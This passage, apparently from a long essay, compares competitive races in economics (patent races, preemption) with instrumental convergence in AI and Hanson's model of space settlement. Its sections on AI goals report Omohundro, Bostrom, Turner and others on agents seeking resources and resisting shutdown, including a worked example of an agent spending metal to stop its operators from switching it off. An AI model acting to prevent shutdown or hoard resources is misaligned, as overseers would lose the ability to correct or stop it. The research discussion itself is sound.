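Two contestants waste even more if each tries to maximise the difference between its own result and its rival's. Anything a contestant wins counts twice, once as its own gain and once as its rival's loss, so it spends twice as much. Together they spend the full value of the prize when m = 1, and more than that when m is higher. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that natural selection can also produce such overspending.

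Sharing the prize reduces the waste without removing a contestant. If the loser receives 25 out of 100, the winner gets only 50 more than the loser, and with m = 1 the contestants' combined spending falls from 50 to 25. However, *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests* finds that giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort, as long as equal contestants have a stable level of spending.

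### Rivals who are too far behind

In Loury's and Lee and Wilde's models, a firm that has worked for ten years is no more likely to make the discovery tomorrow than one that started today. No firm can fall behind, so every rival matters until one of them makes the discovery. Vickers remarks that these are not, strictly, models of races, because past effort counts in a race.

In one of the models in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, competition can lead firms to choose speed over efficiency. In each period, a firm can take one step towards a patent, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Firms see each other's progress only at the end of each period. If the patent is worth 100 and is six steps away, one step costs 4, and two steps together cost 12, a lone firm takes one step at a time and spends 24 over six periods. Two firms that start level both take two steps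 at a time. They finish together after three periods, spend a total of 72, and each have an even chance of getting the patent.

But a firm that is two steps behind drops out, because it can't catch up in a single period while the leader keeps moving, and the leader can speed up if the follower gets close. The leader then continues at the cheap pace, as it would if the follower had been removed from the race at the start.

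The lead a firm needs to drive out a follower depends on how long the firms take to see each other's progress. As this delay shrinks to nothing, the smallest lead becomes enough. A rival that works in secret can therefore keep a leader hurrying when a visible rival in the same position would have given up. If two firms start level in a long race, they both spend heavily at first, and on average this early spending uses up all the profit the eventual winner could have made, so removing the loser after that would save very little.

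A firm can also have a decisive advantage for reasons other than its position. In Vickers's models with Christopher Harris, a firm may dominate the race because it values the prize more, does research more cheaply or has a lower discount rate. A patient firm may deter an impatient one and then proceed at its own pace.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, doubts that followers give up so easily. In his model, a firm's past learning gives it a chance of discovery even if it spends nothing more. A leader with a lot of knowledge can therefore slow down, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski thinks this fits real cases better, such as the race to sequence the human genome, in which Celera started late but finished a draft first. He had to solve the model numerically, and in some versions the follower works less at first. Still, a rival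 that is behind matters if it has a realistic way to overtake.

### Rivals who never enter the market

A firm with no competitors may still race to prevent them from appearing. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) reviews this argument, which he and David Newbery first made in 1982. Suppose a monopolist earns $90 million from an old process and would earn $100 million with a new one. If a newcomer patents the new process instead, the newcomer earns $40 million and the monopolist earns $30 million, because competition lowers prices. The newcomer would spend up to $40 million to get the patent. The monopolist would spend up to $70 million, because it earns $100 million with the patent and $30 million if the newcomer gets it. The monopolist therefore spends just over $40 million, gets the patent and remains the only seller.

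If no newcomer could enter, the new process would be worth only $10 million to the monopolist. The threat of entry makes it spend four times as much, even though no second firm ever enters the market. Vickers notes that the monopolist may not even use the new process. An agent with no current rivals can therefore still hurry if it has to keep new ones from arising.

According to Gilbert, this result holds only if the highest spender is almost certain to win, the patent is the only way into the market, and the two sides cannot strike a deal. Salant (1982), in his comment on Gilbert and Newbery's article, shows why the last condition matters. If firms can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race, and the monopolist never patents to keep others out.

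Uncertainty can reverse the result too. Reinganum showed in 1983 that the monopolist invests less than the newcomer if the time of discovery is random and the new process makes the old one worthless. The monopolist keeps earning money from the old process until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. But Gilbert notes that the monopolist can invest more than twice as much as the newcomer when the old process remains a close substitute for the new one.

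### When a firm without rivals is too slow

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist that fears no newcomers may improve its methods too slowly, and Gilbert sets out the reasoning. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million from an old process, and a new process would earn $100 million for whoever owned it. The monopolist gains only $40 million by inventing it, because the new profit replaces the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. A firm in a competitive industry has almost no profit to lose, so it gains nearly the full $100 million. If the invention costs $70 million, only the competitive firm will develop it.

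The argument is strongest for innovations that make an existing product cheaper to produce. A monopolist that invents a new product can sell it alongside the old one and charge different customers different prices. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that this can give a monopolist more reason to innovate than a firm facing competition has.

This slowness can be a loss because customers often gain from an invention in ways the inventor can't charge for, and the Lee-Wilde race above left those gains out. Suppose the winner still gets 10 but the invention is worth more than that to everyone together. After discounting for delay, the race between two firms delivers about 99 per cent of this total value and the lone firm about 93 per cent. The race costs about 2.7 more, so it is better if the total value is above about 43. An important medicine could easily be worth more than four times what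 its inventor earns from it.

A race for something that already exists, such as land or a deposit of ore, is harder to defend, because outsiders gain little if one contestant seizes it a year earlier. Corchón similarly writes that a social planner might subsidise research but would stop many contests that create nothing.

The replacement effect also means something different for an agent that uses everything it produces. If its current method gives it 60 and a better one would give it 100, it gains 40 by switching and no customers gain anything more, so it is right to refuse to give up 70 for the better method.

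## What an agent's goals imply when it has no rivals

Most goals take resources to achieve, even for an agent without rivals. An agent that wants to build, calculate or protect something can use more material and energy whether or not anyone else wants them.

### Wanting more

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a robot that only wants to win at chess. Even if there were no other robots, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then win no more games, and a reason to acquire more computers, because it could play more games with them. Without careful design, it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

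The paper pairs the drive to acquire resources with a drive to use them efficiently. The chess robot can't use wasted energy for chess, so its goal gives it a reason both to acquire more energy and to waste less.

Rivals can make an agent more efficient. The talk describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person drives in circles, wasting fuel, and a competitor can charge for every leg of the trip. Omohundro argues that markets and evolution only create pressure to fix flaws that some competitor is exploiting, while an AI that can rewrite itself has reason to fix the others too. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure, because removing every inconsistency takes effort and an agent that expects nobody to exploit its inconsistent beliefs may not lose much by keeping them. An agent without rivals might therefore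 be somewhat less efficient, though inconsistencies like the driver's would still waste its resources.

Bostrom's paper introduced the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some means, such as survival, better technology and more resources, serve almost any terminal goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have reason to keep acquiring resources even without competitors. People accumulate wealth largely for status and influence, but an agent with no use for either could still turn more matter into more computers, backup copies and stronger defences. Expansion would also take little effort, because a single spacecraft that can copy itself could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant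 resources to work out how best to run and guard it.

Competition could reduce what an agent takes, since others may already hold everything a latecomer could reach. But Bostrom's argument is about how much a lone agent would take, not how fast. He describes the settlement as gradual, and notes that a singleton faces no unwanted arms races that would push it to develop technology.

### What the theorems prove about timing

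*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions. At each step, an agent decides which resources to put into each region, and the resources in a region determine what it can do there. It chooses the plan that leads to the final state it values most. Some regions contain a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns everything it borrows and yields something extra, as solar panels generate more energy than was used to make them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in such a region, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

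An agent that cares about the region will still change it if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. For example, it would risk losing up to 5 units of value in the region to gain 8 elsewhere. In this model, a powerful AI takes energy from both space and the Earth, unless it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's. Some writers instead expect such an AI to leave the Earth alone because space contains far more energy.

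The model gives the agent no reason to hurry, because only the final state counts. In one example, the regions are rows of bits, and the agent wants every bit to be a 1 except in one region, which it ignores. Burning a bit ruins it but yields a unit of energy, which the agent can use to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. If the other regions contain enough zeros, every best plan burns all the bits in the ignored region, or all but one. The agent wastes nothing by its own standards, but anyone who lived in that region loses it. The result is the same whether the agent burns one bit per second or one per century.

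*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose one path leads to a single final situation and another to a choice of two, and each of the three has a random value between 0 and 1. The first path is worth 1/2 on average and the second 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of its two options. The second path includes the best of the three situations two times out of three. Shutdown is usually a single final situation. If 99 others are open to the agent, avoiding shutdown is best under 99 per cent of such random goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers don't choose goals at random.

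The agent's patience matters in these proofs. An agent that cares only about its next step has no general preference for the path with more options. The most widely applicable theorem covers the opposite extreme, an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. Even a century-long detour doesn't lower that average, so the agent has little reason to hurry. The theorem predicts where such agents tend to end up, but not how they get there. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

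In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that these results rely on narrow assumptions, such as separate regions or rewards that add up over time. Tarsney's own version covers any agent that maximises the expected value of its final outcome. Tarsney confirms that power is useful for most goals, but finds that ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its goal. The idea that power is useful predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would include an agent about to lose its last rival.

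### Five goals for a lone agent

Whether a lone agent hurries depends on the form of its goal. Suppose an agent has 100 tonnes of metal and wants to make paperclips, a standard example of an arbitrary goal. Suppose also that finishing in T years ruins 1/T of the metal it uses, so a two-year job ruins half and a hundred-year job ruins 1 per cent. The paperclips count towards its goal only when the whole job is done.

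**An undiscounted total.** An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, whenever they arrive, never finishes, like the agent in the small model that faced no danger and felt no impatience. A slight danger is enough to change this. If an accident has a chance h per year of destroying everything, the agent maximises

100·(1 − 1/T)·exp(−hT),

and the best T satisfies T(T − 1) = 1/h. With h = 0.001, it takes about 32 years and ruins about 3 tonnes.

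The agent might instead want to maximize the total number of years its paperclips exist. If it spends T years on the job, everything ends after L years, and there is no other danger, that total is proportional to (1 − 1/T)(L − T), which is largest when T is the square root of L. With ten billion years ahead of it, the agent takes 100,000 years to finish and ruins one kilogram of material.

**A discounted total.** Impatience has the same effect as the accident in this calculation. With a discount rate of 0.05 per year, the agent takes 5 years and ruins 20 tonnes of metal, while with a rate of 0.5 it takes 2 years and ruins half the metal.

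But an impatient agent may also acquire less. For example, a spacecraft might use 1 unit of resources today and bring back 2 units in 30 years. At a discount rate of 0.01, the return is worth about 1.5 units today, so the agent launches it. At 0.05, the return is worth only about 0.45 units, so the agent doesn't launch. The more impatient agent wastes more of what it has and leaves the distant resources alone. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a singleton might not develop a technology. But discounting doesn't necessarily stop an expansion that already returns more than it uses. Delaying a launch by 100 million years shrinks the present value of the resources it uses and of those it returns by the same factor.

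An agent whose goal is to make 60 tonnes of paperclips within ten years uses about 67 tonnes of metal if it takes the full ten years, and 80 tonnes if it finishes in four. If it has any other use for the metal and nothing can go wrong, it takes the full ten years. With a deadline of two and a half years, it would need all 100 tonnes.

Without a deadline or any danger, a bounded goal of making 60 tonnes gives the agent almost no reason to prefer one speed over another. Any schedule of two and a half years or longer meets the target, and leftover metal doesn't count toward it.

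If the agent faces the same 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an accident and wants the best possible chance of making its 60 tonnes, it uses all the metal and finishes in two and a half years. Its chance of success is then 99.75 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent if it had taken ten years. It ruins 40 tonnes to gain three quarters of a percentage point. The agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible ruined only 3 tonnes under the same risk, because it had a use for every tonne.

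| What the lone agent wants | Yearly danger | Time taken | Metal ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | none | never finishes | – |
| As many paperclips as possible | 0.1% | 32 years | 3 tonnes |
| As many as possible, discounted at 0.05 | none | 5 years | 20 tonnes |
| 60 tonnes within ten years, sparing metal | none | 10 years | 7 tonnes |
| 60 tonnes at any time | none | any time from 2.5 years | no preference |
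| The best chance of 60 tonnes | 0.1% | 2.5 years | 40 tonnes |

An agent that wants certainty may not stop when it reaches its target. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance. After six checks, the chance is one in a hundred million. If the agent dislikes making a check as much as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it stops after four. If checking uses up nothing it cares about, it never stops, and it may acquire more resources to continue, even though its goal is small.

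An agent that wants more resources can also want them sooner, if having resources helps it gather more. For example, an agent with a ten-year deadline has a strong reason to rush the start of a factory that doubles in size every year, because starting a year earlier makes the factory twice as large by the deadline. Without a deadline, the factory eventually uses up all the metal within reach. Starting a year earlier then only means finishing a year earlier, which matters little to a patient agent.

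### When delay costs less than risk

In the metal example, speed ruins some of the resource, but it may also raise the chance of losing everything. For this reason, Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed in *Astronomical Waste*, even though each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ potential lives if we count only biological humans.

If the resources stay useful for L years, a delay of D years loses about D/L of their value, while an added probability p of permanent failure loses a share p of their expected value. If L is a billion, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of the value, so an agent with this goal should wait a year if doing so cuts the risk of failure by more than one in a billion. An agent with a discount rate of 0.01 loses about 1 per cent of the value by waiting a year, so it should wait only if doing so cuts the risk by more than about one percentage point, which is ten million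 times as much.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose lives count. If the goal is to benefit people alive now, waiting has a downside because some of them may die before the launch. Bostrom (2026) works through this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, setting aside the interests of future generations. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. If waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and falls slowly.

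*Astronomical Waste* supports waiting millions of years for a small cut in risk, but the later paper mostly supports waiting a few years at most. Neither calculation includes a competitor. In the later one, ageing and disease have the same effect as a rival, because they deprive people who wait of the benefits.

Discounting can even lengthen the wait in the 2026 model. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the centuries of extra life lose most of their value, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full, so launching later makes sense. If life after a successful launch would also be much better than life now, a higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch. The effect of discounting therefore depends on whether hurrying brings a benefit forward or risks something the agent already has.

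### Dangers that act like rivals

People who can shut an agent down can make it hurry as a rival would, even if they don't want any of its resources. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks there is a 5 per cent chance per year that its operators will shut it down before it finishes. It then takes 5 years, ruins 20 tonnes and can expect about 62 tonnes of paperclips, allowing for the chance of getting none. Removing every competitor wouldn't slow it down, because its operators could still shut it down.

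The agent could try to prevent the shutdown instead of hurrying. If it could cut the danger from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent a year, it would go back to its 32-year schedule and expect about 94 tonnes. It would gain by using up to a third of its metal for protection, even though protection makes no paperclips. This resembles the spending in a contest for a prize, except that the other side is trying to keep control of a machine. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an extension of this by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent that has learned a goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations.

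A lone agent may also lose control of its own parts. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, assumes that this can't happen because all parts of an AI share its goal, so none has a reason to betray it. That is a strong assumption for an agent that copies and modifies itself many times. If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of ending up with a different goal, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies does is nearly 10 per cent.

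This danger can make an agent slower. More copies finish the work sooner, but each could become a rival, so a patient agent may prefer to make only a few. Bostrom similarly argues that a singleton unsure of its stability may avoid inventions that would help rebels or make its collapse more destructive. But an agent that can't prevent a split has a reason to use its resources before it loses them.

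Finally, an agent may not know whether it has rivals. It might hurry because of competitors that don't exist, much as the monopolist in the patent race spent money to keep out a newcomer who never arrived. Bostrom writes that we don't fully understand the strategic considerations facing a superintelligence in this position.

### Agents that may not have such goals

All of this assumes an agent that pursues a goal consistently, which AI systems may not do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad also cares about things like fairness and the welfare of others. Showing that AI threatens humanity requires the even stronger claim that many agents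 would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone permanently.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. This objection weakens the prediction that an arbitrary agent will gather as many resources as it can. It matters less for an agent known to want an ever larger total of something, since more resources would clearly help that agent.

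Even without rivals, an agent may hurry because its goal calls for speed. Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a language model can understand an instruction to hurry without taking it to excess, although what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it would do with that much power.

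Training may also fail to give an agent the goal that its trainers reward. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, has argued that trained systems don't in general optimise reward. Turner's later work looks for results that don't require perfect optimisation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from ideal agents to learned behaviour. With Tadepalli, Turner also showed that the tendency to seek power holds for many decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. These results still describe tendencies across a range of possible goals, and they don't establish what any particular system will do.

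Training can also produce a habit of speed that serves no goal the designers intended. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to chop trees as quickly as possible where they were plentiful, then cut down the forest in new surroundings. It kept chopping because the habit had worked in training, so removing a competitor would not have helped.

Thorstad notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and argues that training on a broader range of situations makes these mistakes rarer. That seems plausible for mistakes that training penalizes in some of those situations. But if training rewards quick completion nearly everywhere and rarely penalizes resource use, a broader range of tasks would reinforce the habit of finishing quickly.

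## Whether selection favours the fastest and most wasteful settlers

Competition over many generations can produce a habit of speed, as training can. If hasty agents leave more descendants than patient ones, haste becomes more common even though no individual agent speeds up. Hanson (1998), an economist, applied this idea to space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He mainly wanted to know what astronomers should see if aliens had already spread through our part of the universe, but his model also covers our own descendants.

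### How the fastest come to fill the frontier

In the model, settlers travel in spacecraft that Hanson calls seeds. A seed lands at a star and builds a colony, which grows until it can launch seeds of its own. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it, because nobody can enforce a claim against settlers who move at a large fraction of the speed of light. The model uses these symbols:

- s is how long a colony grows before it launches, and R is the resources it has by then.
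- C is the cost of one seed, so a colony launches N = R/C seeds.
- x is the distance each seed travels, and v is its speed.
- A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip, on average.
- T = s + x/v is the time from one landing to the next.

At an empty frontier, each colony founds G = N/A new colonies on average. After enough generations, the settlers at the leading edge are the ones whose choices make

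x/T as large as possible, subject to G ≥ 1.

The ratio x/T is the average speed of a line of settlers, including time spent at stars. The condition G ≥ 1 means that each colony leaves at least one successor, so the line doesn't die out. At the best choice, G is normally exactly 1. If G were higher, some settlers could fly a little further or leave a little sooner and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier.

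In an example with invented numbers, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those remaining fail every 5 light-years. A colony can launch 16 seeds after 100 years, 1,024 after 200 and 4,096 after 400. In each case, the settlers choose the farthest target they expect one seed to reach.

| Years at the star | Seeds launched | Distance (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
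|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 20 | 140 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 1,024 | 50 | 300 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 4,096 | 60 | 520 | 0.12 |

The fastest settlers leave after 200 years and lose 1,023 of every 1,024 seeds. A frugal line could instead wait 100 years at each star, then launch two seeds towards stars 5 light-years away and expect one to arrive. It would take 1,100 years to advance 50 light-years, compared with 300 for the fastest line, but would use only 20 seeds.

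For a patient settler with no rivals, the frugal pace could easily be better. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide would take 1.6 million years longer. At Ord's rate of loss from the expansion of the universe, the settler would lose about 0.03 per cent of the reachable resources during this delay. A settler with rivals can't choose the frugal pace freely, because faster settlers would reach the stars first.

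The frontier fills with fast settlers even if nobody responds to a rival. Suppose half the colonies wait 200 years before moving on, the other half wait 400, and their descendants do the same. After 10,000 years, the first group has travelled about 1,670 light-years and the second about 1,150, so every colony at the frontier belongs to the first group. This happens whether those settlers leave early out of curiosity, impatience or religious duty. In the patent race, by contrast, each firm spent more because it expected the other to spend more.

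Selection can also favour patience. In the example, settlers could leave after 100 years, but the fastest wait 200 because their colony is still growing quickly. Hanson proves that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, frontier settlers don't launch until growth at their star begins to slow. Once the wave of settlement has a steady shape, they are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the frontier, but they discount returns that fall behind it.

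Frontier settlers would also spend far more resources on tougher seeds. If the number of surviving seeds halved five times instead of ten over the same 50 light-years, 32 seeds could replace 1,024, so the settlers would spend up to 32 times as much on each one.

Settlers who fall behind have the same priorities as the leaders, so they hurry to catch up and don't stay to build anything lasting. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth but ignore resources that take too long to extract, such as most of a star's mass. The model doesn't give the share of all resources the race would consume.

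### What selection needs

Ten years later, Hanson wrote in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the argument holds only if settlers pass on enough of their tendencies to their descendants, differ enough from each other, and race for many generations. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that all his assumptions together would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

The number of generations depends on how far a seed can travel in one hop. With hops of 50 light-years, crossing the galaxy takes 2,000 generations. A line that is 1 per cent slower than the fastest falls a full hop behind after about 100 generations, so selection has plenty of time to act. If a seed could cross the galaxy in a single flight, there would be almost no generations over which selection could act. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in one voyage.

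Differences in speed may also be too small to matter. A comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay that generalises Hanson's argument, points out that with good enough engines, even mildly expansionist civilisations would travel at close to the speed of light, so the keenest could hardly go faster. The essay treats it as obvious that some values favour expansion more than others, but leaves open how strong the resulting selection would be. According to the essay, most selection would probably happen within civilisations, unless a civilisation fixes its values early, which would leave only selection between civilisations.

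Competition may have spread farming even though few people would have chosen it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move, take up farming or die. This supports the idea that competition can spread a less healthy way of life, though it doesn't show that people came to value farming for its own sake.

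Selection also requires that settlers can act independently. Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps all settlers close to one standard personality for a million years. If settlers with that personality preferred slow settlement, settlement would be slow.

Such a government would have to be in control before the race began. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who leaves without permission. Once its growth slows, it can no longer catch them, and its threats and rewards have little effect on the frontier. So even a power with no rivals could create some by sending out settlers it can't control.

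### Racing first and stopping later

In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's argument by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start settling space at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost as well in the race, because they could also travel at nearly the maximum speed and wait to create those lives until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument".

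Carrying a different goal would barely slow a seed down. Any seed needs an AI to run it, navigation data and designs for everything it must build. Instructions for what to do after the race might need only a billionth more storage, and storage is a small part of a seed's mass. If the instructions slowed travel by one part in a trillion, as Shulman supposed for illustration, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts over ten billion light-years. Collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would cause much larger differences.

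Because the universe is expanding, settlers can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years. That distance is too short for this tiny handicap to decide the race, though it eventually would if space were endless. With hops of 50 light-years, a line of settlers that is slower by one part in a trillion would fall one hop behind after a trillion generations, but crossing even ten billion light-years would take only 200 million generations.

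Shulman also expected digital settlers to keep their goals more reliably than animals keep their traits, because they could compare several copies of their instructions and correct any errors. If copying is perfect, selection can only favour some of the first settlers' goals over others. The keenest of the original settlers may then end up at the frontier, but their descendants won't be any keener than they were.

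The Eudaimonians would still burn some of their stars' resources to go faster during the race, because winning more space would let them create more happy lives later. As unclaimed stars ran out, extra speed would gain them less and less, so they would cut back well before the end. They would have no reason to burn the last stars they settled.

Hanson agreed that this could work for a group that controlled a large part of the initial frontier. The group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use its stars for other purposes only once those stars were too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Engineers may find it easier to build self-control into a probe than to find people who have it, but they would first have to know how to give a probe a lasting goal.

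Hanson had already allowed that some settlers might stop racing. A colony might not use up everything when it launches its seeds, and those who remain could give up on the frontier and develop their star. Defending a star takes far fewer resources than invading one, so they could keep it indefinitely and resettle abandoned stars nearby. A few such colonies would be enough to make the empty region behind the frontier busy.

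Hanson says that selection works only weakly against keeping some resources at home. In the earlier example, a frontier colony that keeps 1 per cent of its resources launches 1,014 seeds instead of 1,024. To average one surviving seed, it has to shorten its hop by less than a tenth of a light-year, which slows its line by about 0.1 per cent. Keeping half of its resources would slow the line by about 7 per cent. Colonies far behind the frontier lose even less by keeping resources, since their seeds have little chance of catching up.

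Hanson and Shulman therefore agree that life behind the frontier could be very different from life on it. But Hanson expects the goals of those who stay behind to be somewhat arbitrary, because stopping gives them no advantage in the race, whereas in Shulman's account the settlers stop because they planned to from the beginning.

That plan only suits agents that care about the distant future, since even a race across one galaxy would take 600,000 years at the speeds in the example. An agent with a discount rate of 0.01 per year would care almost nothing about what happened after the race, so it would prefer to enjoy its resources now and lose.

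An agent's goal must also be compatible with whatever the race requires. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* mentions agents that object to causing pollution in space. If going fast causes pollution, these agents can't match the fastest settlers without polluting. Selection would then work against them even if they were patient and planned perfectly.

Finally, goals might change for reasons other than copying errors. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, accepts that error-correcting codes could make such errors negligible, but adds that agents also learn, grow and acquire new abilities, with combined effects that are hard to predict. Stopping every dangerous variant might require a static society that bans experiments, and even that would be too late if some of the original settlers already cared only about spreading. Shulman's argument is therefore weaker if settlers keep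 learning during a race of billions of years, although the same finite reach limits how long selection can act on these changes.

### Whether the haste ends with the race

Competition can therefore make agents hurry in two ways. An agent may speed up, without changing its goal, because it would otherwise lose resources it wants, as the Eudaimonians do. Or agents that happen to value speed may replace the others, which changes the mix of goals in the population.

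Assadi similarly distinguishes two effects competition may have: it may hold everyone to practices they dislike for as long as those practices give an advantage, or it may change what they value. If their values change, being free to stop competing later won't restore the future the original people wanted, because the people choosing will want something else.

While competition lasts, it can be hard to tell settlers shaped by selection from settlers that are only responding to their rivals. Bostrom points out that groups that expect to be outcompeted may give up the activities they value before any rival overtakes them. They would then look like the winners of a long process of selection, even though their goals had not changed.

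The difference would show once no stars were left to claim. Three colonies might have followed the same schedule throughout the race, each launching 1,024 seeds after 200 years. The first wants happy lives, so it stops launching and uses its star to support them. The second has always wanted new territory, so it may stop because none is left, or spend its resources on weapons to take its neighbours' stars. The third only inherited a rule to launch after 200 years, so it keeps sending seeds to occupied stars.

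Removing the rivals ends the waste only in the first colony. Even if the third colony outlived all the others and had the galaxy to itself, it would still put everything it had into seeds every 200 years.

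## How much a race to settle space would use up

In Hanson's model, settlers at a frontier have a reason to hurry, but the model doesn't determine how much of the universe they would use up. That depends on how many resources extra speed takes and how much it helps a settler win. If even the fastest journeys use only a tiny share of the matter within reach, a fierce race could still leave almost all of it intact.

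### What speed costs

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates the cost for settlers with the best technology that physics allows, who can turn matter into energy without loss. Suppose they start with a mass R. They make a share f of it into probes (small automated spacecraft) and convert the rest into energy to launch them. By Einstein's equation E = mc², that energy is

(1 − f)Rc².

The probes have a mass of fR, and accelerating them to a speed v takes

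(γ − 1)fRc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

The factor γ is 1 for a probe at rest and 2 at 87 per cent of c, the speed of light. It grows without limit as v approaches c. Setting the two energies equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

v = c·√(1 − f²).

| Share of mass made into probes | Mass burned per kilogram of probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Years to travel 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
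| 90% | 0.11 kg | 44% | 2,294 |
| 50% | 1 kg | 86.6% | 1,155 |
| 10% | 9 kg | 99.5% | 1,005 |
| 1% | 99 kg | 99.995% | 1,000.05 |

Burning 9 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram of probe, instead of 1, shortens the trip by 150 years, but burning 99 kilograms instead of 9 shortens it by only another 5 years.

A probe is harder to stop than to launch because it has to carry its own fuel for braking. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate how much a probe must weigh at launch to deliver a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from local material.

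| Speed to brake from | Antimatter engine | Fusion engine | Fission engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% of light speed | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% of light speed | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than Jupiter |

A settler with fission engines would be very unlikely to try to exceed half the speed of light, however keen its rivals were. The replicator's mass of 30 grams is a guess, based partly on the fact that a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes, from a design published in 1980, as the upper limit. A replicator that heavy would make every figure in the table about 17 million times larger.

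Gas and dust in space also limit speed, because near light speed even thin gas hits the front of a probe like a particle beam. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting temperature of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed. A thin rod could go somewhat faster, and a heavier probe can carry more shielding, but at some point extra energy no longer adds useful speed.

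Even so, the total bill is small. Armstrong and Sandberg find that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe, by sending probes directly to other galaxies and letting them multiply there. Sandberg's later calculation covers a more extravagant plan, in which settlers launch probes from home to each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at 96 per cent of light speed. The mass of one solar system would pay for about 54,000 tonnes of probes per star. (The paper gives a tenth of this, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

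One solar system can supply the energy settlers would need to expand at a γ of 2. A γ of 100 million, far beyond what any known material could survive, would take about 100 million times as much energy. Supplying it would require about 100 million solar systems, or one in 100 trillion of those within reach. Sandberg concludes that powering a fast expansion takes a very small share of what the settlers could gain by it.

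### Racing a neighbour

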